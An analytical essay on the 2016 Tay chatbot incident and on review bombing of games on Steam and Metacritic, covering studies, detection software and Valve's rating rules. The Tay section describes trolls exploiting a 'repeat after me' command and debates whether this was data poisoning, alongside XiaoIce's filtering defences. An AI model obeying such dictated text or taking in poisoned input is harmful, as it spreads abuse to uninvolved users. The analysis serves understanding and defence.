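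Tay's "repeat after me" command was probably an ordinary hand-written rule. Thomas thought it too much like an order to have come from software built for chatting, and guessed that developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. After a reader pointed out that chatroom bots of the 1990s had similar features, he found the same command among the rules for ALICE, an older chatbot. He noted that he had no access to Tay's code. An anonymous commenter on his post, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, described it as a search engine that involved no AI. This is weak evidence, but it fits what Microsoft later published about Tay's Chinese predecessor.

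If dictation was all that happened, Tay barely counts as a learner, and slower learning would have made no difference. In that case, its forgetting factor in the exponential average was zero, so its output was just the latest input and the displacement vanished as soon as people stopped dictating.

Users didn't dictate all of Tay's offensive remarks. In the middle of an unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found a cached copy of the thread and accepted that nobody had asked Tay to repeat this. The Verge listed other undictated remarks. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said it loved feminism, and it both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity. IEEE Spectrum concluded that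 Tay had "internalized some of the language" of the trolls and repeated it unprompted.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, comes closest to providing a before-and-after comparison of Tay's behavior. A user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim as fact. The project's account doesn't establish whether Tay was replying to the same user, or whether it would have made such a claim without the user's tweet.

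All this is good evidence that Tay could be offensive without users dictating its words, but not that it had learned to be so that day. The material could have been in its data before the launch. A large collection of public posts will contain conspiracy theories, jokes about Hitler and conflicting opinions of feminism, and a program that draws on it without understanding it will contradict itself, as Tay did. Thomas explained the Gervais reply in roughly this way. He thought it was a typical machine-generated sentence, in which the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then applied them to the wrong person. He suggested that the same pattern could have produced a harmless sentence about Gervais and Christianity.

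Tay may also have been responding to the conversation it was in. A chatbot can reuse a user's words a moment later without changing how it talks to anyone else. Fortune reported that Tay would tailor its speech to specific people, which makes this more plausible. A troll who spent an hour sending Tay antisemitic remarks might then have received antisemitic replies that no other user would have received.

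If just one in a thousand of Tay's 96,000 tweets had been appalling by accident, there would have been 96 of them, enough to account for the examples in the press. IEEE Spectrum called the abusive percentage "troubling" but gave no figure. The public saw tweets picked out by people who were looking for the worst, and that selection can't show whether abuse became more common as the day went on.

If Tay was learning live, it would have picked up new phrases or claims from trolls' messages and later used them with people who had no connection to the trolls. None of the accounts above documents this. Microsoft could presumably check its logs, but outsiders have only the surviving tweets and pictures.

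The developers of two less famous bots were more forthcoming. Thomas quotes a programmer whose chatbot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the problem to a single vitriolic user. He left the bot running without resetting it, and over the next few months its racism became much rarer but never quite disappeared, as we would expect from a learner with a long memory. The other bot was part of *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The bot learned from earlier conversations. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* reports that its creator, Anthony Garvan, revealed that it went wrong after the game became popular on the forum site Reddit. These are anecdotes, but they come from the people who ran the systems.

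Dictation probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, and the training text and the immediate conversation probably account for many of the others. Tay may also have done some live learning, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### The data-poisoning label

Later reference works are much more definite about the cause than Microsoft's own apology, including one that Microsoft helped to release. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. It became MITRE ATLAS a year later, according to the University of South Australia. The "Tay Poisoning" entry, in a copy of the matrix's case studies posted on Hack Liberty, states that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data and that users poisoned the data by coordinating to exploit this feedback loop.

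The ATLAS version, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language, which Tay then repeated, unprompted, to innocent users. Thomas had proposed and withdrawn almost the same theory in March 2016.

For this to be data poisoning, the trolls' messages must have entered Tay's training data and changed its later replies. The command shows only that they could put words into Tay's next tweet. The matrix entry cites Lee's post, which never mentions training data, and a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, which says Tay learned from the trolls. But the article's example is the Gervais reply, which has at least one simpler explanation. The label might still be correct, since Microsoft may know things it hasn't published, but "abuse of an unguarded command" describes the main event better on the public evidence.

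The poisoning account nevertheless appears in a Canadian open textbook, where eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses Tay to illustrate the danger. The AI Incident Database classifies the harm instead of the mechanism. It files Tay under discrimination and toxicity, names the AI as the main cause and marks the outcome as unintentional. This avoids the problem, but it leaves out the crowd, which clearly acted on purpose.

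The record does not show how many people attacked Tay, what share of its input they supplied or how long the effects would have lasted. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, so nobody could observe its recovery. The case does establish that a hostile crowd can take up an exploit within five minutes of one person discovering it. Most companies could not organize a response that quickly, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

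### What the developers could have done

Early academic commentary mostly took Tay's learning for granted. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) treated Tay as "learning software", meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argued that somebody can usually trace an error in ordinary software to its cause, because the code is fixed at release. Learning software keeps changing, and even its developers may not understand what it has become. Developers should therefore expect it to misbehave in ways they can't foresee, they concluded, and bear an extra burden of care when they release it to the public. The three had been issuing similar warnings since 2008.

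The argument is sound for systems that learn, but it fits the "repeat after me" command badly, because a hand-written rule is ordinary software. Someone who knew the code could have found the rule before launch, so Thomas blamed poor quality control. If he was right, Tay's most damaging fault was the predictable kind that Miller and colleagues contrast with those of learning systems.

Their practical advice holds up better, because it doesn't depend on how the abuse arose. They wrote that professional standards required at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours, and they doubted that Microsoft had been watching closely. They also asked whether the company withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the public reaction to them. With proper monitoring, they wrote, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets and the attackers would never have known whether they had succeeded.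 That would require staff to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds a tweet, Microsoft would have needed eight or nine people working without a break, which would have been tedious but manageable for a company of its size. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported a similar proposal made at the time by the AI commentator Azeem Azhar. He suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed its replies, or else blocking a list of terms or narrowing the range of answers.

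Miller and colleagues also thought that Tay might have avoided learning bad lessons if it had assessed the credibility of the people writing to it. This resembles Resnick and Sami's influence limits and has the same drawback. On launch day every user was new and had no record, so a cautious system would have learned almost nothing from anyone, and Tay was on Twitter for only one day. Assessing credibility also wouldn't have helped against the command unless Microsoft had restricted the command to trusted users too.

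### XiaoIce, the predecessor that lasted

Microsoft had reason to expect a better result. XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China in May 2014, had some 40 million users by the time of Lee's apology. He presented Tay as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recalls that some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. More polite users in China may not fully explain the difference, because XiaoIce's designers had not relied on politeness.

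XiaoIce changes with user input. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a database that pairs messages with replies. Its developers started with conversations from public websites and, after the launch, added XiaoIce's own chats with users. By May 2018 they had collected more than 30 billion pairs, and 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

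A user's words pass several checks before they can influence anyone else's conversation. Software labels each pair of message and reply by topic, emotion and other features. It keeps only pairs whose replies suit XiaoIce's character, a sympathetic 18-year-old, and discards those with personal information or inappropriate content. When a new message arrives, the system searches the database for up to 400 possible replies. A ranking program, trained on examples people graded from 0 to 2, scores them for relevance, coherence and fit with the character. XiaoIce picks at random from those above a set score. If none qualifies, or if the user's message contains something improper, it uses a reply an editor wrote in advance.

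The 2018 version had other sources of replies, including a neural network, added only in August 2017, that composed new ones. In March 2016 XiaoIce's general conversation still depended on retrieval, so if Tay was closely related to XiaoIce, the anonymous commenter's "search engine" was a fair description. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how closely related the two were.

The size of the database gives less protection than it might seem to, because a retrieval system looks for the closest match instead of averaging all the pairs. Ten thousand planted conversations would be only one in three million of XiaoIce's pairs, but on a subject that few people had ever raised, a handful of planted pairs could supply most of the candidates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the database covers new and rarely discussed subjects poorly. For those subjects, protection against a coordinated group depends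 on the filter and the ranking program.

The developers' own decisions are harder to manipulate quickly. They judge XiaoIce mainly by the average length of its conversations with millions of users, typically over one to six months. They chose this long period partly because bland questions can prolong a single chat but drive people away in the long run. The long period should also limit the effect of a sudden burst of manipulation, since one bad day is at most about a thirtieth of the total. However, it also makes the measure slower to reflect real changes, as longer averages usually do.

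Tay had protections too, but they had gaps. Lee wrote of "a lot of filtering", and the prepared answers about Eric Garner support this. Ingram, however, found no sign of automatic filters for racist labels and common expletives. Both could be true if the filters covered certain subjects but did not check dictated text. A final check on every outgoing message would have caught many of the dictated slurs.

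A word filter would not have caught every offensive reply. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a plain "Yes" can be offensive in the wrong context. Tay's reply to a user about Gamergate, "i think i do", contained no word that a filter could have blocked.

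## Observational studies of review bombing

Nobody outside Microsoft could count Tay's attackers or measure what they changed. Review sites leave a much better record because they publish reviews with dates, scores and usernames. Researchers have used that record to work out when review bombing happens, who takes part and how large it gets. The record doesn't include reviewers' reasons, so researchers have to infer them from the text, the timing or the platform's own verdict, and their counts depend heavily on which of these they use.

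### Eighty-nine episodes on Steam

In the largest study, Ribeiro found that established users drove most incidents on Steam. Ribeiro listed 157,825 games and, between July 2024 and February 2025, collected the reviews of the 83,420 that had any. This yielded 103.7 million reviews by 37.6 million people. To identify review bombs, Ribeiro relied on Valve, which marks a period on a game's page when its staff have judged a surge of reviews to be off-topic. Valve had marked 118 games this way.

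Ribeiro then read the reviews from the marked periods and discarded 29 of the games. Sixteen had received many positive reviews at once, apparently to promote them. Seven showed no consistent off-topic complaint (people who panned *Tools Up!* mostly wanted better multiplayer features). Four had marked periods longer than three years, probably by mistake, and two had fewer than 300 reviews in total. One of these, *Chicken Bomb*, had only six, so evidently both Valve's staff and its software make errors. That left 89 games with one episode each.

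The 89 episodes contain 292,916 reviews. The 11.8 million given in the dissertation's abstract is the total number of reviews the 89 games have ever received. Even 292,916 overstates the number of protesters, because it includes every review posted during the marked periods, and 124,703 of those were positive. Ribeiro sorted the positive reviews by topic, and about nine tenths of those that fitted a topic were about how fun the game was, how it played or, for one group of games, driving trucks. Most of these reviewers were presumably ordinary customers, and some may have been loyal defenders. Ribeiro suspects that others clicked "recommended" to avoid Valve's detection while still protesting. Something similar happened to *Total War: Rome II*, where people posted rants about female generals under a positive rating.

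*War Thunder*, a free game of tank and aircraft battles, accounts for about a third of the total reviews. It drew roughly 100,000 in 44 days in 2023, after its developer made it harder to earn items without paying. The other 88 episodes average about 2,200 reviews, closer in size to the invented weekend campaign of 600 than to the famous cases. Ribeiro counted 11 episodes in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 9 in 2023, and suggests that the peak came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when several studios took a public position and some of their players retaliated. Players targeted five games by CD Projekt Red, the Polish studio behind *The Witcher 3*, over the same statement, so the 89 episodes represent rather fewer than 89 separate disputes.

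Most of the marked periods lasted between 10 and 100 days. If hostile reviews dominated for that long, many campaigns would have outlasted an update threshold of 11 days. But the marks show only when Valve considered the reviews off-topic, and hostile reviews may have dominated for just one week of a 40-day period, then gradually declined.

The games were mostly well liked beforehand. Outside the episodes, about 80% of them had fewer than one negative review in five. During the episodes only about 8% did, and the median share of negative reviews rose above 50%.

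How much a review-bombing episode could change a game's lifetime score depended almost entirely on how many other reviews the game had. For 40% of the games, the episode supplied less than 1% of the reviews Ribeiro collected, so it could move the lifetime score by at most one percentage point, though it would have counted for more before later reviews diluted it. The episode for *Halo Infinite* had 898 reviews, or 0.25% of the game's total. *Feed the Cups*, a small cooking game whose developer had made sexist remarks in an interview, received 7,752 reviews in about a month. These were nearly 60% of its total, so the lifetime average gave it almost no protection.

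### Who took part, and when

About 260,000 people posted a review during at least one review-bombing episode. They had played the game for a median of about 125 hours, compared with about 100 for other reviewers, and had reviewed five games each, compared with seven. Their reviews were about as long as anyone else's. The playtime is strong evidence against throwaway accounts, since 125 hours is a long time to play just to make an account look genuine.

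It is weaker evidence that protesters are more devoted than other players. Most episodes happen late in a game's life, when its owners have had years to accumulate hours, whereas the comparison group includes people who reviewed the game in its first week. The participants also include bystanders who posted positive reviews during an episode, which blurs any difference between the groups.

Only about 10% of participants appear in more than one episode, and 1.38% in more than two. Ribeiro concludes that each controversy draws a different crowd. That seems right, and the true share of repeat protesters may be even lower, because someone who reviewed several CD Projekt Red games over the same statement would count as a repeat participant. A system that blocks attackers based on their participation in earlier episodes would miss most of them, since about 90% appear in only one.

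Of the 89 episodes, 78 (87.6%) began more than a year after the game's launch. Ribeiro takes this to mean that review bombing rarely concerns launch bugs and usually follows later events, such as a controversial update, a price change or a political statement. Valve's labels probably exaggerate this pattern, because Valve marks reviews as off-topic only when they concern something unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game. A crowd that attacks a broken game on its first day is on topic by that definition, so it would never have entered the data.

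Valve's labels are also inconsistent. The largest episode in the set is the *War Thunder* protest, which was about whether players can earn items without paying, and that seems highly relevant to a future customer. Ribeiro read the reviews by hand and could remove Valve's false alarms, but could not add campaigns that Valve had never marked.

The text of the reviews also doesn't settle what people wanted. Ribeiro's software assigned about 87,000 of the 168,000 negative reviews to one of its main topics, and three quarters of those were accusations of fraud or demands for a refund. Such complaints appeared in reviews of 87 of the 89 games, whatever had set off the dispute. One Russian reviewer of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* objected to the developer's politics and then regretted being unable to get a refund. Ribeiro calls this a shared vocabulary of protest, in which people express political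 grievances as consumer complaints. A program that looked only for commercial words would have misclassified many of these reviews as ordinary dissatisfaction.

### A launch-week fight on Metacritic

Sony released *The Last of Us Part II* for the PlayStation on 19 June 2020. Trailers and other advance material had already revealed its two female protagonists and a same-sex romance, so hostile players had time to organise, probably on 4chan or similar forums. On 1 August, Cantone and colleagues collected 65,466 written reviews of the game from Metacritic, where it was the most-reviewed item, and analysed the 51,120 in English.

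Splitting the English reviews into five batches of roughly 10,000 shows how opinion shifted. The first two batches took two days each to arrive, the third and fourth took five days each, and the last took most of July. Very low marks dominated for the first four to six days, and the user score sank below 5. High marks then took over, and after 40 days the score had settled at around 5.7, still well below the site's typical 7.

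Of the English reviews, 37% gave the game 0 or 1 and 33% gave it 10. Some of the people who gave it 10 admitted that they didn't think it deserved full marks and were trying to cancel out the attack. To measure how common such motives were, Cantone and colleagues searched the reviews for keywords. They found political vocabulary in 14%, words related to sexuality and gender in 10%, and remarks about critics, scores or other reviewers in 39%. The last group had more tens than zeros and ones. The search was crude, since its list included the fragment "scor", which would also match praise for the musical score. But the broad finding that many reviewers had come to argue about the ratings themselves is plausible.

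Defenders and attackers looked much alike. Of these accounts, 79% had never reviewed anything else on Metacritic, and the share was similar on both sides, at 80% of those who gave a 0 and 84% of those who gave a 10. Both sides wrote short reviews with a narrow vocabulary, while people who gave a 6 wrote the most varied ones. A filter that discarded short, extreme reviews by new accounts would have removed reviews from both sides, including a slightly larger share of the defenders' reviews.

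In *Review Bombing*, the published version of the study, Tomaselli, Cantone and Mazzeo (2024) describe the impact of fake reviews as small, which fits the earlier finding that under 4% looked very suspicious. However, Metacritic may have deleted some fakes before the researchers collected their data, and they could not see ratings without text.

The counter-campaign added a second bias in the opposite direction, so the rise from under 5 to 5.7 is not evidence that the score recovered its true value. Nobody knows what the score would have been if both groups had stayed away. It rose slowly because it was a mean of all ratings, which kept the first week's zeros at full weight. English reviews averaged 5.0, Spanish ones 6.1 and Portuguese ones 7.3. Perhaps the campaign involved mainly English speakers, though Cantone and colleagues warn that people who choose to write in their own language may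 not be typical of their country.

### Why the two sites attract different campaigns

Steam's ownership rule probably affects when campaigns happen as well as who joins them. A game takes time to gain a large number of owners, and the event that angers them often comes long after launch. On Metacritic, people who disliked what they had heard about a game could attack it on the day it came out. Ribeiro suggests that the rule may also limit how far a protest spreads from game to game.

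Owners of a game can review-bomb it over a complaint about a different game. In 2019, the publisher of *Borderlands 3* decided to sell it only through a rival shop. The game had no Steam page, so players posted negative reviews of *Borderlands 2*, which had been on sale for more than six years. Valve marked the reviews posted from 3 to 15 April as off-topic.

*The Last of Us Part II* was newly released, so it had no older reviews to steady its score. The first day's score would have been the average of that day's ratings whether Metacritic had used a lifetime average or weighted ratings with a half-life of a hundred days. Only a delay, a threshold or a judgement about the raters could have made a difference.

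The contrast may be partly due to how the researchers chose their cases. One study covers the 89 episodes left from a platform's list, and the other covers a single notorious episode. Cantone and colleagues say they can't claim that every review bomb provokes a counter-campaign.

A broader search of Metacritic suggests that such fights are rare. *A network-based matching design for text mining of hyper-polarised online reviews* (Cantone and Tomaselli, 2024) examined 40,665 items and classed 218 as highly controversial, about one in 190. Sexual identity, religious morality and politics were typical subjects in the reviews of those 218 items. The reviewers' language also suggested that they knew they were joining a public controversy, which fits the many remarks about other people's scores in the reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*.

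### How well software recognises a review bomb

Operators would not need to slow changes to their scores if they could reliably tell a campaign from an honest change of opinion. Three attempts at automatic detection show that such reliability is still far off, although their results are hard to compare because each defined a review bomb differently.

Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, found 68 games that critics had rated at least 4 points higher than users did on a 10-point scale. These games had 52,863 reviews in English, an average of 777 each, compared with 80 for other games. No game had a gap that large in the opposite direction. Coronado-Blázquez labelled a review of one of these games as bombing if its score was 0 or 1, and trained a program to predict the label from the review's words. The program was right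 88% of the time. It missed 27% of the reviews labelled as bombing and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

That is a respectable result for predicting a score from text, but the label contains no information about coordination. A customer who gave 0 because the game kept crashing would count as a bomber if enough others did the same. Coronado-Blázquez acknowledges that some games are released in very poor condition and improve later, as *Cyberpunk 2077* did. The definition can also miss real review bombing. *The Last of Us Part II*, with a user score of 5.7, would have qualified only if critics had given it at least 9.7.

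The words most typical of the "bombing" reviews concerned companies, money, nostalgia and broken promises. Political terms were not among them, possibly because the study covered only PC games. Coronado-Blázquez points out that the best-known political campaigns targeted PlayStation exclusives.

*Quando as Avaliações Viram Bombas* (Ribeiro, Pimentel and Melo, 2024) collected about a million Metacritic reviews and kept the 1,645 games with at least 50 reviews. It used news reports to label 31 of these games as targets of review bombing. A program then sorted the games into two groups by the number of reviews and ratings, the toxicity of the language, the amount of swearing and the share of near-identical comments. One group contained 15 of the 31 targets and 11 games that the press had not named.

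Those numbers show why accuracy is a poor measure for something so rare. The program classified 98.4% of the games correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would have managed 98.1%. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the program catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

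An F1 score is never far above the lower of precision and recall, so a program can't score well by raising the alarm constantly or hardly ever. Here precision was 15 out of 26 and recall 15 out of 31, which gives an F1 of 0.53. The program missed some attacks for simple reasons. Metacritic had deleted the hostile comments on *Bastion* and *Toy Soldiers*, and the attack over *Borderlands 3* had taken place on Steam.

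Ribeiro's program did better on Steam, with an F1 of 0.67. (Coronado-Blázquez's reached 0.86, but that figure averages in its success at recognising ordinary reviews. Calculated the same way, Ribeiro's is 0.83.) Ribeiro also took on the more ambitious task of finding when an episode happened, dividing each of the 89 games' histories into 30-day periods and labelling a period as review bombing if it overlapped one of Valve's marks by even a day. A first attempt used only the wording of individual reviews. It missed over 90% of the bombing reviews, which look much like other reviews when read individually, and its F1 was no more than 0.17. Looking at whole periods worked far better, and the most useful clues were how far the reviews had strayed from the game's usual subjects, what share of them was negative, and how much they differed from the month before.

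The best version had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.69. Of the 133 bombing periods in that test, it would catch about 92 and miss about 41, and it would raise around 45 false alarms. False alarms would be a bigger problem across the whole shop, where Valve's marks yielded only about one valid episode a month. The program wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary periods, so if it checked 10,000 games each month with the same error rate, it would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Games that have never had an episode may be easier to classify, but Ribeiro tested the program only on games that had had one.

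It also relied on data that an operator would not have during an attack, because two of its features compare a period with the following month and with the game's entire review history. Its labels came from Valve, so a perfect score would mean only that it agreed with Valve's staff.

### Helldivers 2 and the case for review bombing

One of the largest review-bombing campaigns ever seen on Steam targeted *Helldivers 2*, a cooperative shooter that Sony published in early 2024. Ribeiro's 89 campaigns cannot include it. They total 293,000 reviews, a third of them about *War Thunder*, which leaves fewer than the 200,000-plus reviews in the *Helldivers 2* campaign. PC players were supposed to link their Steam accounts to a PlayStation Network account, but Sony had suspended the requirement because of server problems at launch. In early May, the company announced that the requirement would return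 on 30 May, with a deadline of 4 June, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation U-turns after Helldivers 2 Steam backlash, scraps mandatory PSN account linking* (2024). The game received over 100,000 negative reviews in less than 48 hours.

Many players objected because Sony did not offer its accounts in every country, so some people would lose a game they had paid for and, as Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out in *Helldivers 2 drops PSN account linking requirement for Steam players*, had been playing perfectly well without an account. Over the weekend, the game disappeared from sale in more than 150 countries. Negative reviews passed 200,000, and Sony dropped the plan on 6 May. LeBlanc (2024) reported in *PlayStation Walks Back Helldivers 2 Changes, PSN Account Linking No Longer Required* that by then the label for all reviews had fallen from "Mostly Positive" to "Mixed", and people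 had also begun to attack the first *Helldivers*.

Sony also faced refund demands and press coverage of the dispute, but people close to the negotiations thought the reviews helped. GamesRadar's *Helldivers 2 Steam rating nosedives* quotes a studio employee who said the refunds and reviews gave the studio "more pull in discussions with Sony". According to PC Gamer's *Operation clean up begins for Helldivers 2 players*, a community manager had encouraged players to make their feelings known in this way and nearly lost the job over it.

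Almost anyone would call this a review bomb, yet many commentators sided with the players. Inverse called their complaint clear and reasonable, whatever one thinks of the tactic. Tech Policy Press' *What review bombing tells us about the future of dissent* argues more generally that platforms suppress reviews that interfere with commerce, and so silence legitimate dissent. Its examples include Valve's handling of the 2019 protests over exclusive deals and Google's 2021 removal of about 100,000 reviews of the trading app Robinhood.

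People usually object that protest reviews make a score useless for telling shoppers whether they will like the product. *Helldivers 2* did play exactly the same in early May as in April, when about 85% of its reviews were positive. But for shoppers in countries without PlayStation accounts, the sudden fall in the score was more useful than the earlier high score, because it warned them that the game might stop working within weeks. A rule that delayed the fall by a month would have delayed this warning until after the deadline.

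The recovery was also unusual. Steam lets people change their reviews, and players began urging one another to do so as soon as Sony gave in. Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024) counted over 200,000 positive reviews within a couple of days of the reversal, and the overall label returned to "Mostly Positive". The rating climbed from a low of about 19% to above 70%, according to VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 is no longer the most negatively reviewed game*.

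The mathematics of memory was based on ratings that never change, but if enough people revise theirs, even a lifetime average can recover in days. This requires a crowd that is still organised and has got what it wanted. About 237,600 negative reviews remained when VideoGamer counted them, from players who were still unhappy, had other complaints or never came back to edit. Protesters' reviews stay if the company refuses to give way or they lose interest.

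### Did it cost the games players or sales?

PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest* argues that Steam's labels have an unusual effect because shoppers can't easily overlook the words "Overwhelmingly Negative" in red. Player counts offer one rough check on this effect. VideoGamer reported that after Sony reversed its account rule, *Helldivers 2* was gaining players again and had reached its highest peak of the month so far. This recovery is consistent with either the protest or the rule itself having driven players away.

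The game's reviews slumped again in 2026, this time over a disliked update and a question-and-answer session with the developers. Only 38% of recent reviews were positive, yet the player count held steady, according to Windows Central's *You had lightning in a bottle*. A very bad recent score therefore does not necessarily drive away existing players, and the reviewers may well have kept playing.

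Player counts can't show how a review bomb affects sales, because they mostly count people who already own the game, while the score is meant to influence people who don't. In their Metacritic study, Ribeiro and his co-authors cite earlier research in which games with higher scores sold more copies. But good games tend to get both high scores and high sales, so the correlation doesn't show how many sales a game would lose if protesters lowered its score and nothing else changed. Comparing sales before and after a review bomb doesn't isolate the score's effect either, because the event that provoked the reviews may itself have put off buyers.

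## Platform rules that delay, exclude or reweigh ratings

Valve, which can see how many copies each game sells, says in its guide for developers that it hasn't seen a correlation between review bombs and purchasing behaviour, but it gives no figures there. It has still revised its review rules several times since 2017, partly to deal with review bombs. Other sites have adopted waiting periods, proof of purchase or tests of agreement. All these rules make ratings slower to change by delaying or excluding feedback, including some from honest reviewers.

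### The options Valve turned down in 2017

In September 2017 the studio behind the game *Firewatch* condemned the YouTube star PewDiePie after one of his outbursts and threatened copyright claims against his videos of the game. Many players responded with negative reviews. GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How* reported that the game's recent score fell to "Mixed" while its overall score stayed at "Very Positive".

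By then, Valve had examined earlier review bombs and found that scores generally returned to their previous level. When a score didn't fully recover, Valve believed the issue behind the protest had made later customers less happy. Scores seemed to end up about the same whether or not the developer gave in to the protesters.

This is useful evidence that most displacement is temporary, but weaker evidence that the complaints were irrelevant to future customers. People who would have minded may have read about the dispute, bought something else, and so never reviewed the game. If a game adds intrusive copy protection and everyone who hates copy protection stays away, its score will recover completely.

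Total Gaming Network reproduced much of Valve's reasoning about how to respond. One option was to remove the score and make shoppers read the reviews, but players had asked for a score. Another was to lock reviews for a short time after a sudden distortion, as stock exchanges suspend trading in a share. Valve was confident that a real fault would still lower the score after the lock ended, so the lock would have worked as an update threshold that only delayed the drop. Valve rejected the lock because it didn't want to stop players from voicing their opinions. It also considered accepting reviews during the lock without counting them, which is close to what it did two years later.

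The third option was to base the score on much more recent reviews, so that a review bomb would drop out sooner. Valve had already introduced a 30-day score in 2016, but it decided against going further because the scores of all games would fluctuate more, including games that nobody had attacked.

For the invented game with 40 reviews a day, a 7-day window would end the weekend campaign's effect after a week instead of a month, but the recent score would fall to 25% instead of 53%. In an ordinary week, chance alone would typically move the score by 2.4 points, about twice as much as with the 30-day window. For a game with only five reviews a day, chance would typically move the score by nearly 7 points. Most games are never bombed, so Valve would have made many games' scores noisier to shorten the effect of campaigns against a few.

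Averaging reviews over a game's lifetime also introduces bias. Valve observed that most games' reviews slowly get worse even if the game doesn't change, because the people most confident of liking it buy it first. A lifetime average therefore still includes these early buyers' enthusiastic reviews when later, more doubtful customers consult it.

In the end Valve left the scores alone and added a chart of positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime, with a warning about unusual periods. According to GamesBeat, the warning on *Firewatch*'s page read "High volume of negative reviews detected: September 11-September 16". The chart discards no honest feedback, but it doesn't reduce displacement, and shoppers have to work out for themselves what happened.

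Critics doubted that many shoppers would bother with the chart. MetaFilter's *it's easy to spot temporary distortions in the reviews* (2017) collected several of their responses. Patrick Klepek of Waypoint pointed out that the chart was hidden until someone clicked on it. Adi Robertson of The Verge tried to use it to investigate *Firewatch* and found that the most highly rated review called the developer childish without explaining why. A shopper who had never heard of PewDiePie would have had to look elsewhere for the explanation. PC Gamer argued that Valve would eventually have to decide which review bombs were unjustified and was avoiding that decision.

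### Dropping the whole period

In March 2019, Valve announced that it would leave off-topic review bombs out of Steam scores. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the announcement. Software flags unusual review activity on every Steam game, as close to real time as Valve can manage, without identifying the cause. Staff then investigate. If they decide that the surge is an off-topic review bomb, they mark the dates, notify the developer and exclude every review from those dates from the score. The reviews remain on the page, and shoppers can change a setting to have them counted again.

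Valve tested the software on Steam's entire review history and found many reasons for unusual activity, with off-topic review bombs accounting for only a small number of cases. A rule that automatically froze the score at every surge would therefore mostly have frozen it for sales, updates and genuine faults. Having a person judge each surge avoids this, but the hostile reviews count until that person decides, so shoppers see the distorted score for at least the first few days.

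Valve also leaves honest reviews from the marked dates out of the score, because its staff can't read every review. It argued that the score would still be accurate because review bombs are temporary. The Next Web (2019) objected that this shut out people uninvolved in the dispute, even though Steam already had two scores and a chart to put the surge in context.

Valve's argument is sound for a short period. If it dropped the invented game's bad weekend, it would lose 80 ordinary reviews along with the 600 hostile ones, and the recent score would still be based on 1,120 reviews. But most of the marked periods Ribeiro studied lasted at least ten days, and some lasted months. Valve tells developers that a surge calms down after a few days. If that is right, many marked periods exclude weeks of fairly ordinary feedback. Over two fifths of the reviews that the rule discarded in Ribeiro's episodes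 were positive. A marked period longer than 30 days can also leave the recent score with no reviews to count, so it wouldn't reflect an update that broke the game in the meantime.

Valve used the rule 44 times in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). The site had worried from the start that Valve would help large publishers that complained loudly and neglect small studios, and the only case it could identify was the *Borderlands* series. Ribeiro's list includes small games such as *Feed the Cups*, which partly eases that concern. But Valve advises developers in its guide to contact it if a review bomb is affecting their score, which probably favours those who know whom to ask.

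The rule affects only the score. In 2026, developers complained to The Guardian that Valve lets abuse and bigotry spread unchecked in reviews and forums, according to Wccftech.

### Which complaints count

Valve judges a complaint by whether it is relevant to future customers' happiness with the game. It said it had long debates before classing copy protection and changes to licence terms as off-topic. It reasoned that the general player doesn't care much about them, and that those who do are often willing to read further before they buy.

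The company doesn't apply that standard to individual reviews. Its guide tells developers that business practices are a valid subject for a review, and that even reviews moderators have flagged as off-topic count towards the score. A single complaint about copy protection therefore lowers the score, but a thousand in one week may not. This makes some sense as a defence against bursts, because scattered complaints reflect how many customers care about an issue, while a campaign reflects how well they have organised. But a studio usually adds copy protection or changes its terms on a particular day, so customers will complain at the same time even if they haven't coordinated.

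A case from July 2025 shows how hard it is to decide which reviews are relevant. Valve excluded negative reviews of *Craftopia* that players had posted over what they saw as a lack of updates. GAMINGbible (2025) supposed that Valve did so because the game had received an update about a week earlier. That would make the complaint false, but Valve's rule concerns relevance, and customers choosing an unfinished or evolving game have good reason to care whether its developer is still working on it.

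Valve had given a similar example of relevant news in a 2019 post, copied in RPG Codex's *Positive "Review Bombs"*. It wrote that if a studio laid off the team running an online game, the score should probably reflect that. The post was about a surge of positive Steam reviews for *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which contains a detailed model of Notre-Dame in Paris. Players posted the reviews after the cathedral caught fire and the game's publisher, Ubisoft, pledged money for the rebuilding and gave the game away on its own shop.

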